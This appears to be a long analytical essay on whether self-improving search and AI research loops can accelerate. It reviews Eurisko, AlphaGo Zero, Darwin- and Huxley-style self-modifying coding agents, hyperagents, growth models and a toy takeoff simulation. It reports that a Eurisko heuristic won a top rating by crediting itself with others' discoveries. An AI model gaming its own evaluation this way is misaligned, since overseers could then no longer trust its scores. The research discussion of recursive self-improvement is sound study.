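Suppose an evolutionary search is adjusting ten numbers, and the score falls off evenly in every direction from the best point. Each trial adds random noise to all ten numbers and succeeds if it lands closer to the best point than the current candidate. The successful landing points form a ball around the best point, with a radius equal to the current candidate's distance from it. If the noise is much larger than that distance, halving the distance makes successes about a thousand times rarer, because it divides the ball's volume by 2^10.

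The one-fifth rule, which the engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed in the 1970s, prevents this. The search increases the noise when more than a fifth of recent trials have succeeded and reduces it when fewer have. The noise then shrinks with the distance. Success density stays near one in five, and each halving of the distance takes about the same number of trials, a few dozen in this example. Other evolution strategies store a mutation size inside each candidate and let that size mutate too, so the sizes that produce good copies survive with those copies.

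CMA-ES also adapts the shape of its noise. In a long, narrow valley, a round cloud of candidates mostly lands on the steep sides. Once CMA-ES has stretched its cloud along the valley, it progresses about as fast as it would in a round bowl.

In these methods, results improve later proposals, contrary to the third premise of the argument against acceleration. A search that would otherwise nearly stop advances steadily, at best gaining the same number of correct digits with every thousand trials. It does not accelerate, because once the noise suits the problem, further adjustment can only keep it that way.

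### Learned optimisers and Eurisko

People designed the one-fifth rule and CMA-ES, but a program can also search for such rules. In 2021, Metz and colleagues trained a population of optimisers with the optimisers themselves instead of a hand-designed one. The optimisers started from random settings and improved slowly, then faster as they became better at training themselves. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues credit Robert Lange and colleagues with extending this approach to gradient-free search in 2023. The speed-up Metz and colleagues saw is a case of positive feedback, but it began with optimisers that barely worked, so it does not show that a good optimiser would keep improving at a rising rate.

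Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, was a much earlier attempt. Lenat had already written the Automated Mathematician (AM), which used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to propose and judge mathematical concepts. Eurisko's heuristics were pieces of Lisp code that the program could change and test (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). One heuristic could therefore produce another, which the program then used in later searches.

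Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded in 1984 that AM had worked largely because short pieces of Lisp correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful idea. This happened less often as the concepts moved further from the ones Lenat had supplied, and other subjects lacked a language that matched their ideas so closely.

Eurisko also lacked a reliable way to score its heuristics. Lenat described one that earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of heuristics responsible for valuable discoveries. According to Ren and colleagues, Eurisko relied heavily on its user to judge its output and remove unproductive heuristics. They take this criticism from a 1987 thesis by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey. If this criticism is right, the user did much of the selection, and Eurisko could improve no faster than the user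 could work.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had no such difficulty with scoring, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Its tree search uses a neural network to decide which moves to examine and to judge the positions they lead to. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move.
2. Gradient training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game.
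3. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The search picks better moves than the network would pick alone, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. In 2017, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated the network alone at 3,055 on the Elo scale and the full program at 5,185. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero started with random play and took 36 hours to overtake the AlphaGo program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Its rating rose by thousands of points on the first day and much more slowly over the next two. A version with a larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It finished 327 points above AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, and its rating had also levelled off.

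AlphaGo Zero improved its own searcher throughout training, though its Elo gain per game fell. The choice of scale matters because every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a small gain in points is a larger gain in odds. The network's size, the number of simulations per move and the learning algorithm stayed the same within each run. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people designed the learning algorithm. AlphaGo Zero is also far from blind search, since it trains its network with gradients and uses the network to choose what to try.

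### From proof to testing: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which could change any part of itself, including its learning algorithm. It rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the rewrite can replace the part of the program that searches for proofs.

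Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Whether the tool helps depends on the model and the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each iteration has four steps:

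1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. Examine the records of the parent's test runs and propose one feature that might help.
3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

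Every new agent first attempts 10 tasks, and those that pass attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source Python projects, the most promising agents attempt 200 tasks in total. The archive keeps weak agents because some of them have strong descendants. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 iterations, the share of SWE-bench problems solved had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of tasks. The agents had gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing exact pieces of text. They had also begun to attempt a problem several times and use another model call to choose the best attempt, which adds to the cost of every task.

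Zhang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the system to find out what each contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to acceleration. When the original agent wrote every change, scores rose early and then tapered off. Letting improved agents write the changes added 11 percentage points on SWE-bench. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%, so a smaller share of trials was wasted. The task and self-modification both require programming, so an agent that gets better at one tends to get better at the other.

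On Polyglot, the corresponding gap is only five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gap is therefore probably not due to a single lucky run, though repeating the runs of the reduced versions too would strengthen the comparison.

Some of the improvements also worked with other language models. The best SWE-bench agent, which evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent, which was tested with o3-mini as it evolved, raised one Claude model's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and the other's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot figures suggest that the agent was fitted mainly to o3-mini.

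Neither the model's weights nor the rules for keeping the archive and picking parents changed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts the cost at more than $22,000.

Later language models have surpassed these results. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified before it had made any changes to itself. Ordinary progress in language models had brought a larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification. The benchmark has also become less informative because its problems have probably appeared in newer models' training data.

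### Choosing which agent to build on

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that high-scoring agents make good parents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Similarly, in laboratory evolution, the strains of *E. coli* that eventually took over had at first been less fit than the strains they replaced.

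The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its own results combined with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 14 of 20 tasks, while A and its descendants together have solved 45 of 100. Agent B has solved 10 of 20, but B and its descendants together have solved 60 of 100. The Darwin machine would favour A if both had the same number of children, and the Huxley machine would favour B.

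As Liu and colleagues describe it, the Huxley machine draws a random estimate of the success rate of each agent's family from a beta distribution, which is wide when the family has few results and narrow when it has many. It builds on the agent with the highest estimate, so it still occasionally picks one whose family has few results. It creates a new agent only when N^α is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of tests so far and α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.6, for example, 200 tests allow about 24 agents.

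The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this method of choosing parents but gives the parent more information when it edits its code. The Darwin and Huxley machines base each edit on one failed task. The Mendel machine can also show an agent its records from two tasks, which may reveal a common fault, or how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task. Liu and colleagues compared it with the Huxley machine, using the same starting agent and model for both, with 200 tests and 24 new agents each.

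| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Edits cost about the same in both systems, so the comparison of gain per trial is fair. But the systems differ by only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeated runs. Another result suggests that luck matters. Without comparisons between branches, the Mendel machine scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley machine's 77.9%, despite still having one more kind of edit.

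Fu and colleagues tried to save computation instead. They report that writing a change to an agent costs about $0.12, while testing the result on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. Their system, SIFT, has a language model compare the code of each new agent with that of up to ten strong existing ones, at about $0.04 per comparison. SIFT combines the wins and losses into a ranking and can build on a promising agent before the full test has finished.

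With the same small Qwen model solving the tasks, SIFT reached about the same accuracy on Polyglot as the Huxley machine (31.1% against 30.5%) with about a third less processor time (224 hours against 347). Starting from the Darwin machine's original agent, SIFT reached 35.1% in 30 steps, while the Darwin machine reached 30.7% in 80. SIFT used a different language model to write the changes in that test because the original was no longer available. Fu and colleagues regard the two models as comparable, although the replacement scores slightly higher on Polyglot (34.7% against 32.0%).

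Each of these successors achieves more per trial or per dollar than the system before it. People designed all of them by changing parts of the search that the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change.

### Letting the system rewrite its improver

Other systems can edit more of the search. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes Dream-RSI, which is nearly the reverse of the Darwin machine. Dream-RSI improves its exploration policy by replaying records of past discoveries, and leaves the coding agent unchanged.

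*Hyperagents* combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself. In the Darwin machine, a hand-written procedure designed for programming decided what each agent should try to improve. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too, so its task need not resemble self-modification.

The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and on designing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. Each version ran five times for 100 iterations each. The median score on unseen papers was 0.710 with a self-modifying meta agent and 0.0 with the original meta agent. On the robot task, the scores were 0.372 and 0.213. A version of the Darwin machine that people had customised for each task scored 0.590 on the papers and 0.348 on the robot task, not significantly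 worse than the hyperagents' scores.

The starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early gain came from learning the right format.

A further experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better improvers in general. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They held each meta agent fixed and measured the improvement after it had generated 50 new agents. The median improvement was zero for both the original meta agent and the agents from the customised Darwin machine. The evolved hyperagents produced a large improvement, nearly all of it due to their meta agents rather than their task agents.

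This is good evidence that a system can improve its own search in ways that work on a new task. The improvements included persistent memory and performance tracking, which are useful in almost any project. Formatting probably affected the result too, since the starting agent again scored zero because of it.

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) isolated the same effect in text-based games. A single language model plays the games and rewrites the scaffold it plays with. In one of the two versions, it also rewrites the strategy for choosing and testing new scaffolds. Both versions ran for five iterations.

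| Game | Starting scaffold | Search strategy fixed | Search strategy rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Crafter | 11.6% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| TextWorld | 40.0% | 46.0% | 65.0% |
| MiniHack | 0.8% | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| NLE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Average | 18.9% | 33.1% | 41.4% |

Rewriting the search strategy made little difference on unseen levels of another game, where the average over three groups of levels was 76.7% with a fixed strategy and 78.1% with a rewritten one. In NLE, a very difficult dungeon game, the model scored almost nothing at the start, so no scaffold received enough useful feedback to improve.

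### Retraining the model that writes the candidates

All these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged, so its abilities limit what they can achieve. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) instead trains the model on the results of search. The training covered drafting, improving, debugging and combining machine-learning programs on 5,758 tasks, and it made high-scoring programs more likely. In the same search system, with 12 hours per task, the average medal rate on a set of machine-learning competitions rose from 39.4% with the original model to 60.6% with the trained one. A second model's rate rose from 34.9% to 53.0%.

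This resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, in which the results of search improve the network that guides the next search. But *Frontis-MA1* reports only one round, so it does not show whether the trained model's experience would be good enough to produce an equal gain in a second round. The comparison also leaves out the computation spent on training.

AlphaEvolve can improve the model it uses, though less directly. Gemini models write its candidates, and its discoveries can speed up Gemini's training. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important routine in that training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 discoveries that each cut the remaining time by 1%. Google DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

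These gains let researchers do more with the same hardware, but they are small and do not show whether the resulting Gemini models make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next speed-up.

### How to test for acceleration

A fair test gives an evolved improver and the original the same system to improve and the same amount of computation. If the evolved improver produces larger gains per trial, earlier improvements have helped later ones. For improvement to accelerate, that advantage must also grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of further gains.

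Suppose the original improver raises a score by 10 points in the first round, 6 in the second and 3 in the third, while a self-modifying improver gains 10, 8 and 6. The self-modifying improver's lead grows, but its progress still slows. It would accelerate only if its gains rose from round to round, for example from 10 to 12 to 15.

The studies of the Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents and hierarchical self-improvement compared a changing improver with a fixed one, and the changing one usually did better. They kept the number of iterations equal but not necessarily the amount of computation, since an agent that makes several attempts at each problem takes more computation to test. The comparisons of the Mendel machine and SIFT with the Huxley machine control computation more carefully, but they compare search methods that people designed.

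None of these studies shows gains rising from round to round. Zhou reports that the largest gain usually comes in the first iteration and that later gains are smaller. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The study used fixed sets of tasks, an unchanging language model and, in the main experiments, a hand-written rule for picking parents.

The benchmarks make acceleration hard to observe because a score that cannot exceed 100% has to level off, however good the improver becomes. The Mendel machine had less than seven percentage points left to gain on Polyglot after creating 24 agents. A better test would measure something without a nearby limit, such as the computation needed to reach a fixed result.

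### Do most loops saturate?

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) claim more broadly that most autonomous self-improvement loops quickly level off. They suggest that lasting self-improvement requires a system to simulate and evaluate its own operation, and that current language models can only partly do this.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang take their main evidence from studies of models revising their own answers. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a language model criticises and rewrites its answer, but the answer stops improving after a few rounds. A 2024 study by Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also cite research on model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety.

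This evidence supports a narrower conclusion about models that judge their own answers. Such a model has no independent way to tell a better answer from a worse one, which is much the same problem that Eurisko had. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors instead run each candidate on real tasks, and AlphaGo Zero plays games to the end. The studies from 2023 and 2024 also used much weaker models than those now available, and none of their systems improved the revision process itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang do not count how many loops of each kind level off, so "most" is a judgement rather than a measurement.

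Systems that do have outside tests offer better evidence of slowing. AlphaGo Zero's rating curve flattened, the search that found Lion levelled off, and Zhou's gains shrank after the first iteration. But improvement can slow without stopping. Lenski's bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations, although most of their gains came early. Runs of 5, 24 or 80 steps are far too short to show whether self-modifying agents would stop improving or only slow down.

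## The conditions under which improvement accelerates

The pace of a search depends on the number of trials per day, the chance of success and the average gain. All three can change as the system improves, so the search can speed up as it succeeds.

### A search for faster trials

Suppose a search is looking for faster training code, and A is the speed of the best code it has found, as a multiple of the speed at the start. The model below is an original one, not a published result. It makes three assumptions:

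1. Trials run at the rate cA, because code that is twice as fast lets the same processors run twice as many trials.
2. The chance that a trial improves on level A is pA^(−α), where α is the thinning exponent.
3. Each success raises A by a fraction g, which adds gA.

Multiplying these together gives

dA/dt = cA · pA^(−α) · gA = cpg·A^(2−α)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with k = cpg and r = 2 − α. The yearly percentage gain rises only if r is above 1, so α has to be below 1. The table compares four searches that all start out improving at 10% a year.

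| α | r | Speed after t years | Years to reach 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.05t)² | 14 | 18 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 | e^(0.1t) | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 43 | 180 | 612 |
| 3 | −1 | √(1 + 0.2t) | 495 | 50,000 | 5 million |

With α at 0.5, the formula gives infinite speed after 20 years, a result called a finite-time blow-up. No real search can become infinitely fast, so the model must become inaccurate before then. With α at 1, speed grows exponentially. With α at 1.5, it eventually grows as the square of time, and with α at 3, as the square root of time. But after one year, speed has increased by between 9.5% and 10.8% in all four cases, so early measurements would hardly distinguish them.

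When α is 0.5, each improvement takes more trials than the last but less time. When A reaches 4, a trial is half as likely to succeed, but the search runs four times as many trials per day, so successes come twice as often. Improvement can therefore accelerate even though gains become rarer per trial, which is the second premise of the argument against acceleration. *From Grind to Grasp* defines a positive "recursive gain" partly as helping to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work. This search meets that part of the definition only if work means computation rather than the number of trials, because an improvement now takes twice as many trials but each trial takes a quarter as much computation.

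The second and third assumptions fit candidates with a Pareto tail, because a candidate that beats level A then tends to beat it by the same proportion, whatever A is. If α is 2, as in the earlier example of random changes to a program, r is 0, so the search would add the same amount of speed every year.

### When better results do not bring faster trials

Many searches improve something other than their own speed. A network with lower error does not necessarily train any faster. If trials keep running at the rate c, the equation becomes

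dA/dt = cpg·A^(1−α)

The returns exponent is now 1 − α, and growth is slower than exponential for any positive α.

In tuning by random search, for example, if A is the inverse of the gap between the best loss found and the lowest possible loss, α is half the number of settings that matter. With four such settings, α is 2 and r is −1.

Lenski's bacteria also had a fixed rate of trials, so their returns exponent r of about −9.5 corresponds to an α of 10.5 if α also covers the shrinking size of the gains. If fitter bacteria had gone through proportionally more generations per day, r would have risen only to −8.5, and improvement would have slowed almost as steeply.

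In practice, a 10% improvement may speed up trials by less than 10%. If trials run at the rate cA^s, the returns exponent is 1 + s − α, and the percentage gain rises only if s is greater than α. If a 10% improvement leads to about 5% more trials, s is about 0.5, so α must be below 0.5 for the percentage gain to rise. A coding agent may become much better at programming while its tests take just as long to run, in which case s is close to zero.

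### What inefficiency and understanding change

Blind proposals make p small, which lowers k but does not change r. If p were a thousand times smaller, the search with α at 0.5 would take 20,000 years to blow up instead of 20. It would still accelerate, but the first few doublings would take longer than a human lifetime.

The inefficiency of blind search is thus a strong objection to the idea that it could transform AI soon, but it does not determine whether the rate of improvement rises. Better proposals make the search faster without changing whether it accelerates. A language model that makes every trial a thousand times more likely to succeed shortens all the times in the table by the same factor, and a search with α = 3 still slows down just as sharply relative to its starting pace.

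Understanding changes r only if its advantage over blind search changes as the system improves. If the advantage grows as A^b, the chance of success is proportional to A^(b−α), and r becomes 2 − α + b. For example, with α at 1.5 and b at 1, r rises from 0.5 to 1.5, which is enough for acceleration. The advantage could also shrink, because a language model may be better at proposing common improvements that engineers have already published than at proposing those that remain after a system has adopted them.

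This kind of growing advantage does not require understanding. In the earlier example of a search over ten numbers with fixed-size noise, α is 10 if A is the inverse of the distance from the best point. Self-adjusting mutation sizes bring α close to 0, which raises r from −9 to about 1 if the rate of trials is fixed.

The quality of the Darwin Gödel Machine's proposals also depended on earlier success, but its runs were too short to estimate b or to show that b exceeds whatever α is for coding agents.

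### Compute, ceilings and tails

The model holds hardware constant, but in real AI development the hardware changes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. This is the product, rounded down, of a factor of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little under half of this growth. The rest would disappear if the supply of processors stopped growing and improving.

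*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and eight other economists, models a loop in which better AI raises revenue, which buys more computing power, which makes better AI. It shows that this loop can make algorithms improve at an accelerating rate even when the loop running through AI research is too weak to do so alone. Blind search could be part of such a loop if its discoveries were profitable, but the growth would then also depend on new factories, power stations and investors.

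A single number, A, may also be too simple. In the model, the quality that the search improves also lets it run more trials. Faster training code fits this, but it does not by itself make a trained model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They show that narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones doing so.

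Improvements in speed often have a limit. If a routine uses 50% of a processor's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Other limits come from parts of the process that the search cannot change. Suppose a training run has two five-hour steps, and the search can speed up only the second. Even if that step becomes instant, training still takes five hours, so the search can run at most twice as many trials in the same time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, so they predict "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because some parts have not improved.

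Even without a ceiling, growth depends on the shape of the tail. If a trial's chance of exceeding level A is e^(−A), the chance of improvement falls faster than any inverse power of A. Reaching level 20 takes about 22,000 times as many trials as reaching level 10, so running trials twice as fast hardly helps. Growth is roughly logarithmic, whether trials run at a constant rate or at a rate proportional to A. With a normal tail, growth is even slower.

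This result depends on measuring A so that the number of trials is proportional to it. If A counted doublings of speed, each extra unit would double the number of trials, which could offset the falling chance of finding an improvement under an exponential tail. The tail has to be heavy when measured in speed itself, so that a program twice as fast as the current best is not much harder to find late in the search than early.

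### Economic models of research as search

Samuel Kortum's 1997 model of economic growth uses similar mathematics. It treats research as a series of random draws from a distribution of techniques, with firms using the best technique found so far. Steady percentage growth in productivity requires the distribution to have a Pareto tail and the number of researchers to grow exponentially. The extra draws in this model come from additional researchers, whereas in a self-accelerating search they must come from the search's own discoveries.

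Charles Jones showed in "Recipes and Economic Growth" that exponential growth does not require a heavy tail if ideas can combine. N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, so 10 ingredients make about a thousand and 20 make about a million. With a thin, exponential tail, the productivity of the best recipe grows roughly in proportion to N, so productivity grows exponentially if the number of ingredients does.

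In a computer search, each new building block also doubles the number of possible programs without doubling the number the search can test. Jones's route to growth would help a searcher that could dismiss most combinations without running them. A blind search has to run each program to evaluate it, so if the distribution of program quality has a thin tail, the extra combinations alone would not be enough to produce that growth.

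Forecasters of AI more often start from an earlier model by Jones, from 1995, that economists call semi-endogenous growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI systems do the research, and A is how efficiently they use computing power, then L is the computing power C multiplied by A. The equation becomes

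dA/dt = δC^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

When λ = 1 and β = α, this exponent is 2 − α, the same as for blind search. A λ of 1 suits independent random trials, which are as useful in parallel as in sequence. In an evolutionary search, λ would be somewhat lower, because two improvements found at the same time in different copies of one parent cannot end up in the same candidate without recombination. The equation depends only on how fast ideas arrive and how quickly they become harder to find, not on whether a researcher or a random mutation produces them.

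### A simulated search for better algorithms

In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the blogger niplav simulates the search for better searchers more literally, using landscapes in which each point is an algorithm and its height is the algorithm's intelligence. At each step, an AI first moves uphill to a neighbouring point if it can. It then checks every point within a certain distance and becomes the best one it finds. In the code, the number of points it checks grows as the square of its intelligence. An outside supply of resources also grows by 0.1% per step.

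In 9 of 14 runs, the AI's intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, in one case by a factor of about 16. In another run, intelligence rose from 11 to 246 in three steps, then grew only as fast as the outside resources.

Between jumps, the AI stays at a local peak until it can search widely enough to reach a higher one. Its algorithm does not change during this time, so only growth in outside resources can widen the search. Those resources increase nearly eightfold over 2,048 steps, which means that many of the later jumps are not purely self-improvement. The simulation illustrates how a steady increase in resources can produce sudden gains, and how a jump immediately lets the AI search a larger area.

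niplav's simulation gives little evidence about real algorithms. niplav ran each landscape only once and generated it with a method designed for drawing mountains, which makes most heights fairly similar, whereas most random programs are useless and a few are far better than the rest. Partly for this reason, niplav has since written in the comments that they no longer fully support the post.

### Generation time

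It takes time to go from one improved system to the next, because somebody or something has to write the code, train the model and test it. The growth equation leaves out this delay by treating improvement as continuous, as if each discovery helped the search immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the delay the generation time and shows that a vertical asymptote, where capability reaches infinity by a fixed date, is impossible if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

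If each cycle takes at least a day, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is also finite, however fast the gains grow.

Improvement reaches a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The paper takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and then run on the faster machines. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. If the generation times instead fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., their total would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote even with enormous gains in each cycle.

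The same limit applies to the blind search with α at 0.5. Suppose its trials always take the same time, but better code lets it run more of them in parallel on the same hardware. The best of n independent trials is then typically around n². If a system at level 10 can run 10 trials at once, the next level is about 100, followed by 10,000 and 100 million. Growth is much faster than exponential, but the level never becomes infinite in a finite time. After ten rounds the level would have more than a thousand digits, so some other limit would stop the search long before then.

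Generation times differ greatly between ways of improving AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a range from seconds for a new scaffold to months for better pretraining and decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology. The methods with short generation times improve only a small part of the system. The paper argues that an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold without changing its language model would probably run out of improvements quickly.

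The paper describes one sequence as quite plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth temporarily becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than before, and then levels off as improvements run out. Even without any acceleration, AI that made research ten times faster would produce a decade's progress each year.

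A local measurement cannot show whether such growth would ever become vertical. Monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% are accelerating, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Measuring r as 1.2 over one period would be some evidence of acceleration during that period, but r could fall below 1 later as the easier improvements run out.

### Estimates of the returns to research

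The available estimates of research returns come from work by people and, more recently, by language-model agents. Both know a good deal about what they are trying to improve, so these estimates do not measure the returns exponent, α, for a blind search. They do show how uncertain α is even where researchers have the most data.

Cunningham and colleagues report that in traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, r is well below 1 when research effort stays constant. They also cite Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), who found the same for software and AI algorithms unless other feedback loops are included. The most important of these loops is better AI adding to the research effort.

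To find out whether this loop is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% increase in research effort
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms are more efficient

Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1. The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training computation, and the calculation assumes that more efficient algorithms have the same effect. It takes the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A one-point rise in the index must then increase research effort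 by about 15% for progress to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase in productivity is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. The researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also note that the benefit of each extra point seems to be rising, so the average may understate the current effect.

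The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates by Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill and colleagues (2025), Ho (2026), and Gundlach and colleagues. The table applies the same formula to each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples each year. The second row is the published calibration, and the other rows are new calculations.

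| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Required increase in effort per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough for acceleration, so the published result is not safely below the threshold. This does not show that progress is accelerating, because the tenfold figure may describe a period when research effort also grew faster, and the 9% is probably too high. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, calls the calibration very loose in a note on the paper and says it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Two of the nine economists work at METR.

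### The dispute over compute

The largest disagreement is about whether more AI researchers would be useful without more processors for their experiments. If thinking and experiments can substitute for each other, a laboratory with a million AI researchers could design a few excellent experiments instead of many mediocre ones. But if research needs both in fixed proportions, most of those researchers would be idle until processors became available.

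Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, using changes in their relative cost, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. In 2024, OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of released models. This does not show that experiments are irreplaceable, since a company with plenty of processors and few researchers would also run many experiments.

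Training compute may be a second limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past improvements, such as the transformer, saved more computation in larger models. In the extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only up to a limit set by the available hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less restrictive explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year, and might have found different methods if computing power had stayed constant.

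A direct experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

There is less to dispute about blind search, because it relies almost entirely on trials and cannot use extra thought to choose better experiments. On fixed hardware, it can speed up only by making trials take less computation or by changing how it generates candidates. This is why the link between A and the trial rate matters so much in the model.

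### How fast laboratories are moving

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much research their systems do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

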